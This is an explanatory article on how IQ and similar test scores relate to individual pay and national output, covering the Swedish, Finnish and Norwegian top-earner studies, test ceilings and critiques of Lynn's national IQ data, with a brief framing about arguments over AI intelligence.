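# Economic returns to human cognitive ability as evidence on returns to intelligence

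## How much more do people with higher test scores earn?

Returns to cognitive ability are the differences in pay, productivity or national output associated with differences in scores on IQ and similar tests. Researchers have followed tested children into their working lives since the early twentieth century, and US government agencies use the resulting figures to estimate the monetary value of measures that protect children's brains, such as limits on lead in drinking water. People also cite these figures in the dispute over artificial intelligence, as evidence about what greater intelligence would achieve. Some argue from the modest pay advantage of high scorers that an AI far more capable than any human would bring diminishing returns, with each further unit of ability adding less than the one before. Others respond that the gaps associated with test scores are several times larger between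 nations.

### The IQ scale and the wage equation

Test-makers build an IQ scale from ranks. They give a test to a large sample, rank people by their results, and fit the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread, of 15 points. Someone who does better than half the population gets 100, someone who does better than about 84% gets 115, and someone who does better than about 98% gets 130. IQ points therefore measure where a person ranks relative to others. The steps from 100 to 115 and from 115 to 130 are the same size because the test-makers chose that curve, and nobody knows whether they reflect equal increases in problem-solving ability.

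Few large earnings surveys include a proper IQ test. American researchers mostly use the Armed Forces Qualifying Test (AFQT), a military entrance exam in vocabulary, reading and mathematics, and rescale its scores to look like IQ. *Cognitive Performance and Labor Market Outcomes* (Lin, Lutter and Ruhm, 2016) converts each person's AFQT percentile to the matching point on the bell curve. It cuts the percentiles off at 0.25 and 99.75, so nobody in its data can score above roughly 142. *Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations* (Grosse and Zhou, 2021), a review from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, cautions that the AFQT tests learned facts, such as trigonometry, and does not separate able people well from very able ones.

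To get from scores to pay, economists usually fit a log-linear wage equation:

log(earnings) = a + b × IQ + c × (other characteristics) + error

Adding to the logarithm of earnings multiplies earnings, so if b is 0.014, each further IQ point raises earnings by about 1.4% at any starting level. That is $560 a year for someone earning $40,000 and $1,400 for someone earning $100,000. An economist who chooses this equation assumes that the percentage, called the return per IQ point, is constant. Grosse and Zhou call the evidence for this assumption mixed, and the pattern among the most able and best paid needs separate treatment.

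### Why a weak correlation can go with a large pay gap

Psychologists more often report a correlation, which measures how closely two things move together on a scale from −1 to 1. A much-cited figure for test scores and income is 0.23. It comes from a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies. The meta-analysis first appeared in 2007 and was reprinted in Strenze's (2015) dissertation, *Intelligence and socioeconomic success*. Strenze included only studies that tested people at least three years before recording their income. Across all 31 samples, with 58,758 people, the correlation was 0.20. It was 0.23 in what Strenze called the best studies, where the average person was under 19 when tested and over 29 when reporting income. Both figures are corrected upward for error in the tests and in the income reports. In the best studies, test scores correlated far more strongly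 with education (0.56) and occupational status (0.45) than with income.

Squaring 0.23 gives about 0.05: in a statistical sense, test scores account for some 5% of the variation in income. It is tempting to conclude that ability hardly matters for pay, and that does not follow. The slope, meaning the average amount of extra income that goes with extra IQ, also depends on how unequal incomes are:

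slope = correlation × (SD of income ÷ SD of IQ)

Lin and colleagues report average labour income of $31,942 at ages 28–29 in their American sample, with an SD of $27,714. Twenty years later the average was $51,548 and the SD was $65,556. Using the same correlation of 0.23 at both ages, the formula implies that one SD of IQ goes with about $6,400 more a year at the younger age, or 20% of the average, and about $15,100 more at the older age, or 29%. The correlation is low because many other things also make incomes vary, but they don't shrink the average gap between high and low scorers.

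The correlation depends on how researchers measure income. An earlier meta-analysis by Bowles, Gintis and Osborne found a correlation of 0.15, but Strenze points out that they averaged coefficients from equations that already contained other predictors. Marks (2023), in *Has Cognitive Ability Become More Important for Education and the Labor Market?*, cites correlations of 0.38 and 0.41 for two cohorts of young Americans, based on the logarithm of income averaged over time. Averaging removes much of the effect of luck in any single year, and the logarithm keeps a few very large incomes from dominating the result, so one would expect higher correlations.

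### Dollars per point in one American cohort

The best-known estimate of the pay gap in dollars comes from *Do You Have to be Smart to be Rich?* (Zagorsky, 2007). Zagorsky used the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979 (NLSY79), which has interviewed the same Americans repeatedly since 1979. He compared the AFQT scores of 7,403 participants with the finances they reported in 2004, when they were in or near their forties. With a variety of other factors held constant, each additional IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year. Ohio State University's press release, *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007), gives the lower figure as $202, and journalists repeated it. The release also gives a widely quoted gap of $6,000 to $18,500 a year between people with IQs of 100 and 130. The bottom of that range is based on the $202 figure, and would be about $7,000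 using $234.

To compare Zagorsky's dollar range with the percentages in other studies, we can adjust it for about 25% inflation between 2004 and 2014 and divide it by the average labour income that Lin and colleagues found for the same cohort in its late forties. This gives very roughly 0.6% to 1.5% per point.

Zagorsky's finding on wealth, which attracted more attention, was that IQ had no statistically distinguishable relationship with net worth. Scientific American reported that people with an IQ of 105 had a higher average net worth than people with an IQ of 110. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2008), the regressions did associate each extra year of schooling beyond a certain point with over $2,200 more in net worth, and divorce with over $28,000 less. Zagorsky said the data could not explain how high scorers earn more without owning more, though the data suggested that high scorers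 save less.

The lack of a distinguishable relationship between test scores and wealth is poor evidence that ability has no effect on wealth. Wealth varies far more between people than income does, which can hide a modest link. The comparison was also between people in otherwise similar circumstances, so it leaves out any wealth that high scorers gain through those circumstances. The result is still a fair warning against treating income as the whole of economic success.

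Financial distress followed a quadratic curve, with people of somewhat above-average IQ doing best. In Ohio State University's published figures, 7.7% of people with an IQ of 75 or below had credit cards at their limit. That share peaked at 12.1% around an IQ of 90, fell unevenly to 5.4% at 115, and then rose again. Above 125, about 6% had reached their card limits and 11% sometimes missed payments. Bankruptcy followed a similarly irregular pattern.

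### The range of estimates

Zagorsky's result sits in the lower half of the literature. Grosse and Zhou collected estimates from rich countries and found returns of between 0.5% and 2.5% per IQ point. Compounded over 15 points, the distance from the average person to someone at the 84th percentile, those rates give very different pictures:

| Return per IQ point | Extra pay for 15 more points |
|---|---|
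| 0.5% | about 8% |
| 1.4% | about 23% |
| 2.5% | about 45% |

A study of men who finished high school in Wisconsin in 1957 gives one of the lowest estimates. With family background held constant, they earned 0.58% more per IQ point at age 35. Without any controls, the difference was 0.75% at 35 and 1.39% at 53. A Swedish study that followed a cohort from age 20 to 65 found a difference of about 1.3% per point, while another Swedish study, of younger workers, found only 10% per standard deviation, or roughly 0.7% per point. David Salkever produced the highest estimates in 1990s research on lead poisoning, at 2.09% per point for men and 3.63% for women, without controlling for family characteristics.

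Grosse and Zhou settle on 1.4% more income per point, averaged over a working life. They take this estimate from *Cognitive performance and labour market outcomes* (Lin, Lutter and Ruhm, 2018), the journal version of the 2016 paper, because it allows for family background and some personality traits. A point was associated with 1.3% more income at age 30, 1.8% at 40 and 2.2% at 50. Studies of people in their twenties and early thirties, the source of most older American estimates, therefore understate the return.

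Lin and colleagues offer two reasons for the rise. Employers cannot see a new worker's ability directly and learn about it slowly, so pay catches up with productivity over the years. Early skill also makes later learning easier, so small initial differences grow. The lifetime figure stays near the age-30 figure because returns are low in the early twenties and because the calculation discounts later income by 3% a year.

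Lin and colleagues calculated the 1.4% by fitting a straight line to income in dollars, rather than a log-linear equation, and dividing the slope by average income. They kept people with no earnings in the sample. On this linear model, 15 points go with about 21% of average income, instead of the 23% that compounding would give. The choice of model hardly matters for gaps of that size. It would matter enormously over 50 or 100 points, but nobody in the sample is that far apart, so we can't tell from the data which model is right at the top.

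Income also depends on hours worked. In the 2016 paper, between two-thirds and three-quarters of the income effect came from higher hourly wages and the rest from longer hours. Over a lifetime, an extra point was worth about 1.1% more income to men and 1.8% more to women. Hours explain much of this difference, since the effects on hourly wages were similar. Lin and colleagues suspect that higher scores partly protect women and minority workers from getting less work than they want. This benefits the workers, but it does not mean that they produce more per hour.

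### What happens when researchers add controls

Nobody assigns IQ at random, so every one of these figures depends on what the researcher holds constant. The 2016 paper shows this within a single dataset. Its estimates, converted here to percentages per IQ point, fall as the list of controls grows:

| Held constant | Age 28 | Age 38 | Age 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Family and personal background | 1.3% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
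| Also marital status, region, city or country | 1.3% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Also self-esteem, sense of control, sociability | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.7% |

Background accounts for most of the fall. Educated parents tend to have children who score well, and they also help those children into good jobs in ways unrelated to the score. If an equation leaves out parental education, its estimate for the child's IQ includes both effects. Leaving out personality causes a similar problem, because inattentive children do worse on tests and later earn less. Grosse and Zhou cite studies in which traits such as conscientiousness and perseverance predict earnings better than cognitive ability does. Lin and colleagues had only three crude personality measures and say that fuller ones might lower the estimate further.

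When Lin and colleagues added years of education to the equation, the effect of test scores on income fell by about half. That lower estimate leaves out part of the effect of ability, because able people stay in school longer and the schooling then raises their pay. But schooling also raises test scores, especially on the AFQT, which covers things people learn in class, so an estimate that doesn't control for schooling attributes some of its effect to ability. Both things happen, and no choice of controls in an ordinary wage equation can separate them. The estimates with and without the control for schooling are best read as rough lower and upper bounds on the effect of ability, provided the other controls are adequate.

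Random error in the tests, such as a low score after a bad night's sleep, has the opposite effect and makes the measured return too small. Strenze uses an average reliability of 0.83 for intelligence tests, meaning the correlation between two sittings some months apart. If random error of that size were the only flaw, a measured return of 1.4% would correspond to a true return of about 1.7%, but other biases inflate the estimates. Grosse and Zhou describe work by James Heckman, Jora Stixrud and Sergio Urzua, who corrected hourly-wage estimates for both test error and these biases and got a figure modestly below the uncorrected one.

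High scorers may also earn more because of the score itself, rather than the ability it measures. American colleges select partly on admission tests that correlate strongly with IQ, and some employers test applicants. If good positions are given out by test score, a high scorer earns more even where the extra ability adds nothing to the work. Strenze calls this the credentialist explanation and found only one published study that had tried to measure it directly. Scores still predict success after researchers allow for parents' education, occupation and income, and they predict income at least as well as any of those does, which is evidence against the idea that IQ merely stands in for a privileged home.

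### Adult skills and wages across countries

The most recent international figures come from the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), in which the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tests adults in numeracy and literacy and asks about their pay. *Returns to skills around the world* (Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2015) used the first round of the survey and found that one SD more numeracy went with 18% higher wages among prime-age workers in 23 countries. The Hoover Institution's *The Evolution of Returns to Cognitive Skills Across Countries* (2026) reports an average of 16.7% in 2023, down from 20.3% in 2012. Numeracy is narrower than IQ, but if one SD of numeracy is treated as 15 IQ points, 16.7% is about 1.1% per point.

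Lassébie, Navarro-Palau and Tusz, writing in the *OECD Employment Outlook 2026*, estimated a return of only 11% from the same 2023 round. The most likely reason is that their equation holds years of education constant and estimates a separate return to education, which is 15% for about three extra years. It also controls for parental education, work experience and immigrant background. Personality probably doesn't explain the gap, because the estimates in the Hoover paper barely change when non-cognitive skills are added. Some of the gap may come from the mix of countries, or from job and firm characteristics, such as part-time work and firm size. The OECD chapter is inconsistent about whether the 11% already adjusts for job and firm characteristics.

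The figure drops to 7% when Lassébie and colleagues compare people within the same occupation. This comparison includes the pay difference between a more and a less numerate nurse, but not the extra pay of a numerate nurse who became a surgeon. Much of ability's effect on pay comes through such moves, so 7% underestimates the whole effect.

The choice of controls may also explain why studies disagree about the trend. In the Hoover figures, the return to skill fell by 3.6 percentage points in eleven years. Lassébie and colleagues, who held education and occupation constant, found a fall of 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero, while the return to education fell by 2.2 points. Employers may now pay less for the education and occupations that skilled people tend to have, but about as much as before for skill among people with the same education and occupation.

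American evidence conflicts on whether the effect of cognitive skills on earnings has declined. The OECD chapter cites a study by Gonzalo Castex and Evgenia Kogan Dechter in which cognitive skills had a 30% to 50% larger effect on wages in the 1980s than in the 2000s. *Toward an Understanding of the Returns to Cognitive Skills Across Cohorts* attributes the measured decline to changes in how skills are distributed among young people before they start work. Lin and colleagues found no decline when they compared people in their twenties from the 1979 survey with those from its 1997 successor. Marks cites an increase in the effect between the same two cohorts, from 11% to 21% per SD, after allowing for parents, education and occupation.

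Differences between countries are larger than any of these changes over time. Hanushek and colleagues found a return of 28% per SD in the United States and between 12% and 15% in eight countries, including all the Nordic ones. Returns were lower where more workers belong to unions, where the law makes dismissal harder and where the public sector is bigger. In the OECD's 2023 figures, with schooling held constant, returns ranged from 5% in Korea and the Slovak Republic to 23% in Estonia. It seems unlikely that numeracy raises productivity over four times as much in Estonia as in Korea, so much of the spread probably reflects how each country sets pay. Where employers compress wages, the pay gap between more and less able workers is smaller than the gap in what they produce. Lassébie and colleagues therefore treat wage returns as generally a lower bound on productivity gains.

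## Do the returns shrink or grow at the top?

An average return of about 1.4% per IQ point could mean that each point adds the same percentage to pay across the whole scale, or that the gain shrinks or grows among the highest scorers. Ordinary surveys include too few very high earners to tell. The best evidence comes from the Nordic countries, where the military tested most young men in each birth year and statistical agencies can link their scores to their pay decades later.

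### The Swedish plateau

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the conscription test scores of 59,387 Swedish men with their later wages. The men took the test at 18 or 19, and Fortune (2023) reports that the wages cover ages 35 to 45. Hedrih (2023), in *More intelligent individuals earn more money overall*, reports that average ability barely changed across the lowest-paid 30% to 40% of the men, rose through the middle, and levelled off in the top 10%.

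The levelling began at about €60,000 a year, where average ability was about 1 SD above the mean (an IQ of about 115). The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although they earned twice as much as the top 2–3%, according to Linköping University (2023). The pattern for occupational prestige was similar but weaker. Among accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament, differences in prestige were unrelated to differences in ability.

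Keuschnigg and colleagues had expected a plateau, because they think family resources and luck matter most for reaching the very top. They drew partly on simulations Denrell and Liu published in 2012, which Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains for general readers. Denrell and Liu gave simulated people different levels of skill and put them through a series of trials in which each success made the next one more likely. The most successful people were less skilled, on average, than the moderately successful. Because moderately skilled people are far more common than brilliant ones, those who get a lucky start can outnumber the brilliant at the very top.

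### The opposite result in Finland and Norway

Within weeks, the economist Marko Terviö looked for the same plateau in Finland and didn't find it. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö 2023) used Finnish conscription scores and earnings at the same ages. Below the top tenth of earners, the Finnish and Swedish curves were very similar. Above that point, the Finnish curve became steeper. Among the best-paid 1% of Finnish men, 29% scored in the test's highest band. In Sweden, the share of men in that band stopped rising at the 90th percentile of earnings and fell steeply above the 97th.

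*Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024) then extended the work to Norway, using data on over 350,000 men in each country. The top 1% of earners scored on average 1 SD higher than men with median earnings, who scored about 0.5 SD higher than the bottom 1%. Almost no top earners had very low scores, but some high scorers earned very little. In both countries, average ability rose fastest at the top of the earnings ranking.

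In all three countries, the best paid are about 1 SD above the middle in ability, but the countries differ in whether ability is still rising with pay at that point. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* links the Finnish and Norwegian finding to the claim that top performers in almost any field are extremely smart. The top 1% of earners have an average IQ of around 115, which is well short of extremely smart, though they are also a much broader group than the top performers in a field.

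Terviö considered three explanations for the conflict:

- **Different data.** Owners of businesses can take their income as capital gains instead of earnings, and the two countries may draw the line differently. But leaving business income out of the Finnish figures made little difference.
- **Different test-taking.** Sweden tested men before military service began, so its data include men who never served. Future top earners among them may have made less effort. But over 85% of Finland's top earners did serve, and the few missing men would need to be very unusual to flatten the curve.
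- **Different economies.** Ability may really affect top pay differently in Sweden, but Terviö could not think of a mechanism.

Evidence from Swedish finance fits the last explanation. Böhm's *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart* found that pay in the industry surged while the talent of its workers did not improve, either on average or at the top. If high-paying industries share out profits regardless of ability, top pay will be a weaker indicator of ability. That would explain the conflict only if industries in Finland and Norway did this less, which the Swedish evidence cannot show.

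How Keuschnigg and colleagues chose their sample may also matter. The data section quoted in *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023) describes 670,203 men who entered the labour market between 1991 and 2003, of whom fewer than a tenth remained in the final analysis. Some had taken the test between 1971 and 1977 and were at least 32 by 1991, so any of them who remained in the sample had entered the labour market late. Terviö's data, by contrast, cover whole birth cohorts. When he applied one of the Swedish restrictions, keeping only men with earnings data for all eleven years, the Finnish curve hardly changed.

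A blog post, *IQ & Income*, proposes that ability above an IQ of 115 starts to raise income only after a decade or more of work. In a Swedish breakdown by career stage, average ability still rose with pay among top earners 20 years into their careers. The proposal is plausible, but the main Swedish and Finnish results already use the same ages, so it can explain why they differ only if Swedish men had worked fewer years than the Finns by then. Nobody appears to have settled this. The Finnish and Norwegian team has published its code, so an obvious next step would be to run the same analysis on Swedish records.

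### How able the best paid are, and how well paid the ablest are

The Swedish plateau is a plateau in ability among the best-paid men. The return to ability depends instead on how much the most able men are paid, which can follow a very different pattern in the same data.

Suppose that ability and the logarithm of earnings are jointly normal, meaning roughly that both follow bell curves and are linked by a straight line plus random scatter, with a correlation of 0.3. Returns then don't diminish, because each IQ point adds the same percentage to expected pay at every level of ability. If log earnings have an SD of 0.7, each point adds 1.4%.

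The top 1% of earners are on average 2.67 SDs above the mean in log earnings. To get their average ability, we multiply by the correlation:

0.3 × 2.67 = 0.80 SD, or an IQ of about 112

About 7% of people with an IQ of 145, which is 3 SDs above average, reach the top 1% of earners, compared with 0.7% of people of average ability. But only about one person in 740 scores 145 or higher, so this group makes up only about 1% of those top earners. Most of the others are moderately able people who also had other advantages.

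An average of +1 SD among top earners is therefore no evidence of diminishing returns, since it is slightly higher than the example produces. But the Swedish curve is flat between the 90th percentile of earnings and the top 1%, whereas average ability in the example rises by about 6 IQ points over that range. Chance is unlikely to have hidden such a rise, because even with only about 590 men in the Swedish top 1%, the uncertainty in their average is around half a point.

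Even a real plateau could arise without the returns to ability shrinking. If a few men of ordinary ability got enormously well-paid jobs through family connections, they would pull down the average ability of the top 1%, but an extra IQ point would still be worth 1.4% to everyone else. Keuschnigg and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, which would make the plateau weak evidence about what extra ability achieves.

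The steepening in Finland is also weaker evidence than it seems. People at neighbouring percentiles are much further apart near the top of a bell curve than in the middle, so a curve plotted against percentiles steepens even when returns are constant. The table compares Terviö's results with a version of the example that uses a correlation of 0.4, chosen to fit them:

| Position in the earnings ranking | Average test percentile, Finnish men | Same, with constant returns |
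|---|---|---|
| 80th percentile | 60 | 60 |
| 90th percentile | 68 | 65 |
| Top 1% | 80 | 78 |

The Finnish curve matches the example's closely in the upper part of the ranking but poorly in the lower part, where the Finnish curve is roughly flat and the example's is not. Near the top, the Finnish data look much like constant percentage returns, so there is no need to assume that returns grow there.

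Terviö also sorted men by test score and averaged their earnings, which is the comparison that matters for returns. Their average rank in earnings rose almost in a straight line between the 15th and 90th percentiles of ability, and slightly faster above that. Men in the top 1% of scores spent 11% of their working years among the top 1% of all wage earners. Bratsberg and colleagues also found the steepest rise in earnings among the highest scorers in both countries. But the 98th and 99th percentiles are about 4 IQ points apart, roughly ten times the distance between the 50th and 51st, so earnings can rise faster per percentile at the top without rising faster per IQ point. These results are strong evidence against a plateau in pay for able men, but only weak evidence for increasing returns.

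They are also raw averages, with nothing held constant. The Finnish military also gives a personality test, covering traits such as self-confidence and leadership motivation, and its scores have much the same relationship with earnings. The two sets of scores correlate at 0.41, so some of what the most able men earn may be a reward for personality.

### Patents, doctorates and thresholds

Pay is a poor measure of some achievements, especially inventions that mostly benefit other people. *Parental Education and Invention* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2023) linked European patent records to 1.45 million Finns and, for many of the men, to conscription test scores. About 1.2% of the men were inventors. Terviö reports from this work that the share rises all the way up the ability scale, from under 1% among men below the median to about 7% among those with the highest score on the visual reasoning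 test.

An earlier version of the research, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The social origins of inventors* (2017), found that IQ accounted for 66% of the variation its model could explain in who becomes an inventor, and parental education for 16%. For lawyers, parental education was the main factor, at 53%. Test scores may therefore matter more for invention than for entry to some well-paid professions. But 66% of the explained variation may be a small share of the total, and Aghion and colleagues found that parental education itself has a large causal effect on invention. The jump to 7% doesn't prove increasing returns, because rare outcomes naturally become many times more common among the ablest people, as the chance of reaching the top 1% of earners did in the example.

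The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed Americans who did exceptionally well on tests as children. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* reports that gifted students' rates of doctorates, publications, patents and university tenure are two to eight times those of the general population. *Sustained Attention in Intellectually Gifted Children Assessed Using a Continuous Performance Test* cites a finding by Lubinski and colleagues that students identified in talent searches earned doctorates at 50 times the general rate. The higher figure most likely describes the top 0.01% of children, and the lower ones broader groups such as the top 1%.

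If so, doctorates become much more common even between those two levels. Part of the difference may come from schooling, since children identified as gifted often get a better education. A multiple of 50 also can't grow much further, because if 1% of the population earns a doctorate, 50 times that rate is already half the group.

Comparisons among gifted children are more useful for judging returns at the top than comparisons with the whole population. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, reviewed research on the "threshold hypothesis", the idea that ability stops helping creative achievement beyond some level, and found little support for it. Several of the studies supporting it were small, and researchers who found a threshold disagreed about where it was. Some studies found that creative achievement kept rising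 with ability even within exceptionally talented groups.

The broadest test is by Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*. They used four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain to test whether a straight line or a curve better fits the relationship between youthful ability and later education, work, health and social life. Allowing for curves added an average of only 0.001 to the share of variation explained, and they found no threshold above which higher scores stopped helping.

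The 0.001 doesn't settle the question, because so few people have very high scores. If test scores explain about 5% of the variation in income, and income stops rising above an IQ of 120, a rough calculation suggests that allowing for that plateau would add only about 0.001. Comparing the slope at different levels of ability is a better test. Clearer Thinking did this with its own data and found mostly negligible differences in slope between people with low, average and high IQs.

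Some outcomes change direction as ability rises. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* (Gladstone and Barrett, 2023) found that Britons with low or high childhood scores used less credit than those in between. Most of the other financial outcomes in the study moved in one direction.

### Where the tests stop distinguishing people

Nordic militaries report scores in nine bands called stanines. Each middle band covers half an SD, or 7.5 IQ points, but the top one has no upper limit. It starts at an IQ of roughly 126, so men with IQs of 127 and 160 both get a 9. *Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders* (Nordmo, Sunde and colleagues, 2025) puts the cutoff at the 96th percentile. The top band can also be broader in practice, as in Finland, where the military left the boundaries unchanged for years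 while scores rose, so more and more men qualified for it.

This bunching doesn't explain the Swedish plateau. Top earners there had an average stanine of about 7, well below the maximum, and Terviö found no plateau in Finland with either stanines or finer scores. But stanines cannot show whether people with an IQ of 145 earn more than people with an IQ of 130, which we would need to know to measure returns at the very top.

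Finer scores help less where the test itself is imprecise. The top 1% in Terviö's ranking starts at an IQ of about 135. Wahlkrantz and Melin (2026), in *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, cite evidence that the pattern-completion part of the Norwegian test is imprecise for high scorers and may have a ceiling. Nordmo and colleagues report a reliability of 0.77 for the whole Norwegian test. At that reliability, people who score 145 have an average true score of about 135, because luck raised some of their scores. Where a test is especially imprecise near the top, pay will seem to level off there even if the true return is constant.

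The AFQT, the test used in the American data, is also imprecise among high scorers, and a sample the size of Zagorsky's would contain only about ten people with an IQ above 145. The study of precocious youth partly avoids the problem by giving 13-year-olds the SAT, a college entrance exam meant for students several years older, so few reach the maximum score. Its most selective group, one child in 10,000, corresponds to an IQ of about 156. None of the other studies can distinguish people that far up the scale.

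## Why do test scores predict more for nations than for individuals?

Pay data don't measure any benefit of ability that goes to someone other than the worker. An engineer who catches a colleague's costly mistake, or a voter who helps keep a corrupt minister out of office, creates value that their own wages may never reflect. Economists call such benefits spillovers. Comparing countries is one way to look for them, because a country's output includes what its people do for one another.

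The economist Garett Jones has made this comparison for two decades. Within a country, by his reckoning, one IQ point goes with about 1% higher pay. Between countries, one extra point of average IQ goes with about 6% higher output per head. Over a gap of 15 points, the two rates compound very differently:

- within a country: 1.01^15 = 1.16, or 16% more
- between countries: 1.06^15 = 2.40, or 140% more

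Jones (2011), in *National IQ and National Productivity*, rounds these to 15% and 150%, and his popular book *Hive Mind* says that IQ matters about six times more for nations than for individuals. The ratio depends on the estimate used for individuals. The lifetime figure of 1.4% per point gives a ratio closer to four, which still needs explaining.

### Where the 6% comes from

The main evidence is a set of growth regressions by Jones and Schneider (2006), in *Intelligence, Human Capital, and Economic Growth*. They took 21 variables that earlier research had linked to economic growth, such as investment in equipment and years of openness to trade, and ran a regression for every possible set of three. Each regression also held constant a country's income, primary school enrolment and life expectancy in 1960. National IQ was a statistically significant predictor of growth up to 1992 in 1,327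 of the 1,330 regressions (99.8%).

This result is less decisive than it sounds, because the regressions all use the same test scores and draw on the same countries, at most 51 of them. A flaw in the scores would affect every regression. When Jones and Schneider left out the OECD countries, IQ was significant in only a little over three-fifths of the regressions, which they attributed to the narrower range of scores that remained.

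A national average IQ one point higher was associated with about 0.12 percentage points more growth a year. To convert this into a difference in living standards, Jones and Schneider used a standard growth model in which each country moves towards an income level set by its own conditions, and grows faster the further below that level it is. They estimated that countries closed about 1.98% of the gap each year. Dividing 0.12 by 1.98 gives 0.061, so a country with an average IQ one point higher ends up about 6.1% richer. Comparisons of income and IQ across countries that hold nothing else constant give 6.7% to 8.7% per point.

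Scott Alexander, reviewing *Hive Mind* for Slate Star Codex, questioned whether there was a puzzle, since individual incomes are noisy and averaging over millions of people removes the noise. This would explain a stronger correlation between nations, but not a steeper slope. Correcting for random error in the test scores would raise the individual slope only from 1% to about 1.2% per IQ point. Alexander also pointed to American data in which average income nearly quadruples between IQs of 80 and 120, or 3.5% per point. That is well above most estimates that use controls, but well below the 6% for nations.

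### The trouble with national IQ data

Jones and Schneider took their scores from the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen, who published average IQs for 81 countries in 2002. Lynn and Vanhanen compiled these averages from tests given between the 1910s and the 1990s, and relied on a single study for 36 countries. They also guessed the scores of 104 more countries, sometimes by assuming that members of a racial group score the same wherever they live. Jones and Schneider excluded the guesses and 11 of the weakest estimates.

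The estimates based on actual tests also have serious problems. According to BBC Science Focus' *'It's rigged'*, Lynn's figure for Somalia came from one study of children in a refugee camp. Lynn described himself as a "scientific racist", and critics say his expectations influenced which samples he used. Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of ‘fundamentally flawed’ database* describes a 2010 critique in which the methodologist Jelte Wicherts and his colleagues could not reproduce the low estimates for Africans and called Lynn's selection of data "unsystematic". Lynn's colleague David Becker has since revised the database, but Wicherts says it still has many of the original flaws.

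Rebecca Sear, a psychologist at Brunel University of London, wants journals to retract every paper that relies on the database. She has listed 174 such studies and written to editors at 18 journals. Two papers have been retracted so far. In 2024 *Proceedings of the Royal Society B* retracted a 2010 paper that linked national IQ to infectious disease. Its editors said they found the criticisms of the data convincing, according to Retraction Watch's *Do some IQ data need a 'public health warning?'* (2024). *Cross-Cultural Research* retracted an unrelated paper the following year, and neither paper was by Jones. The publisher Elsevier is also reviewing its papers by Lynn, according to *IQ papers of British 'race scientist' under review after calls for retraction* (Devlin and Pegg, 2024). Late in 2025 Elsevier said its work on the database was nearly complete.

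Jones and Schneider argue that random errors in the scores would make their estimate too small. The critics object that the errors are systematic, with poor countries scoring too low, which has a less predictable effect. If one country is ten times richer than another and Lynn's data put them 30 points apart, income is 8% higher per point. If the true gap is only 15 points, income is nearly 17% higher per point, so exaggerated gaps can also make the estimate too small. But if Lynn chose worse samples for poorer countries, part of the link between scores and income comes from his choices and would appear even if ability had no effect on income. Correcting the 6% estimate requires knowing how much of each kind of error the data contain.

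School achievement tests offer a partial check on the results from Lynn's data. Eric Hanushek and Dennis Kimko published growth regressions in 2000 that used international mathematics and science tests from 31 countries. Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* relies on these regressions. Countries with higher scores grew much faster, even with East Asia left out, and a one-SD difference in scores went with more growth than nine extra years of average schooling. Like Jones, Hanushek and Kimko found that scores were much more strongly linked to national growth than to individual earnings, so the puzzle does not depend on Lynn's data. Across the 27 countries in both datasets, Lynn's scores also correlate closely with Hanushek and Kimko's two indices of test performance.

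School tests have a different weakness because they measure what pupils have learned. A high national score may reflect good schools, or the competent government that runs them, as much as general ability. A link between these scores and economic growth is therefore good evidence that skills and growth go together, but weaker evidence about intelligence.

### What immigrants' pay shows

Jones and Schneider (2010), in *IQ in the Production Function*, separated the effect of workers' own ability from everything else about their countries by comparing immigrants from many countries working in the United States, where they shared the same laws, roads, employers and technology. Immigrants earned about 1% more for each additional point of average IQ in their home country, with or without adjusting for education. This matches the figure for individuals within a country. Jones and Schneider used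 this result to calculate that the effect of national IQ on workers' own productivity explains about one-sixth of global inequality in the logarithm of income.

The two rates together imply very large pay rises for people who move. If a country scores 30 points below the United States, its output per head is less than a fifth as large at 6% per point. At 1% per point, its emigrants earn about 26% less in the United States than immigrants from a country with the American average. A typical worker who moved would therefore earn more than four times as much with no change in ability, if pay at home was proportional to output. Jones accepts that such gains are real, and in *Hive Mind* he describes migration lifting people out of "dollar-a-day poverty".

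Emigrants aren't typical, however. If those who leave poor countries are unusually able, their American pay makes their home countries look more productive than they are, and the true private effect is above 1%. Weak English, foreign qualifications that employers don't recognise, and discrimination would have the opposite effect by lowering immigrants' pay for reasons unrelated to ability. Either way, most of the income gap between countries seems to depend on where people work. Ability could still explain that part of the gap if a place's productivity depends on the ability of the other people there, and Jones thinks it largely does.

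### Saving, cooperation and policy

Jones's first explanation is capital. People with higher scores tend to be more patient, so they save more, and their savings pay for machines and buildings that make everyone more productive. In his data, national IQ correlates at 0.64 with a country's ratio of capital to output. But the effect of IQ on an individual's patience looks small. In a German experiment that Alexander describes, participants chose between €100 now and a larger sum in a year, and a 15-point difference in IQ corresponded to a difference of about €2.50 in the sum they required.

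Capital also adds to the effect of ability without any extra patience, because it pays to install more equipment where workers are more productive. Jones and Schneider report that this raises the private 1% to between 1.5% and 4%. The standard formula divides the 1% by the share of income that does not go to capital. The result is 1.5% if capital gets a third of income, the usual textbook assumption, and 4% if it gets about three-quarters. Even 1.5% may count some of the effect twice, because abler workers within a country probably get better equipment already.

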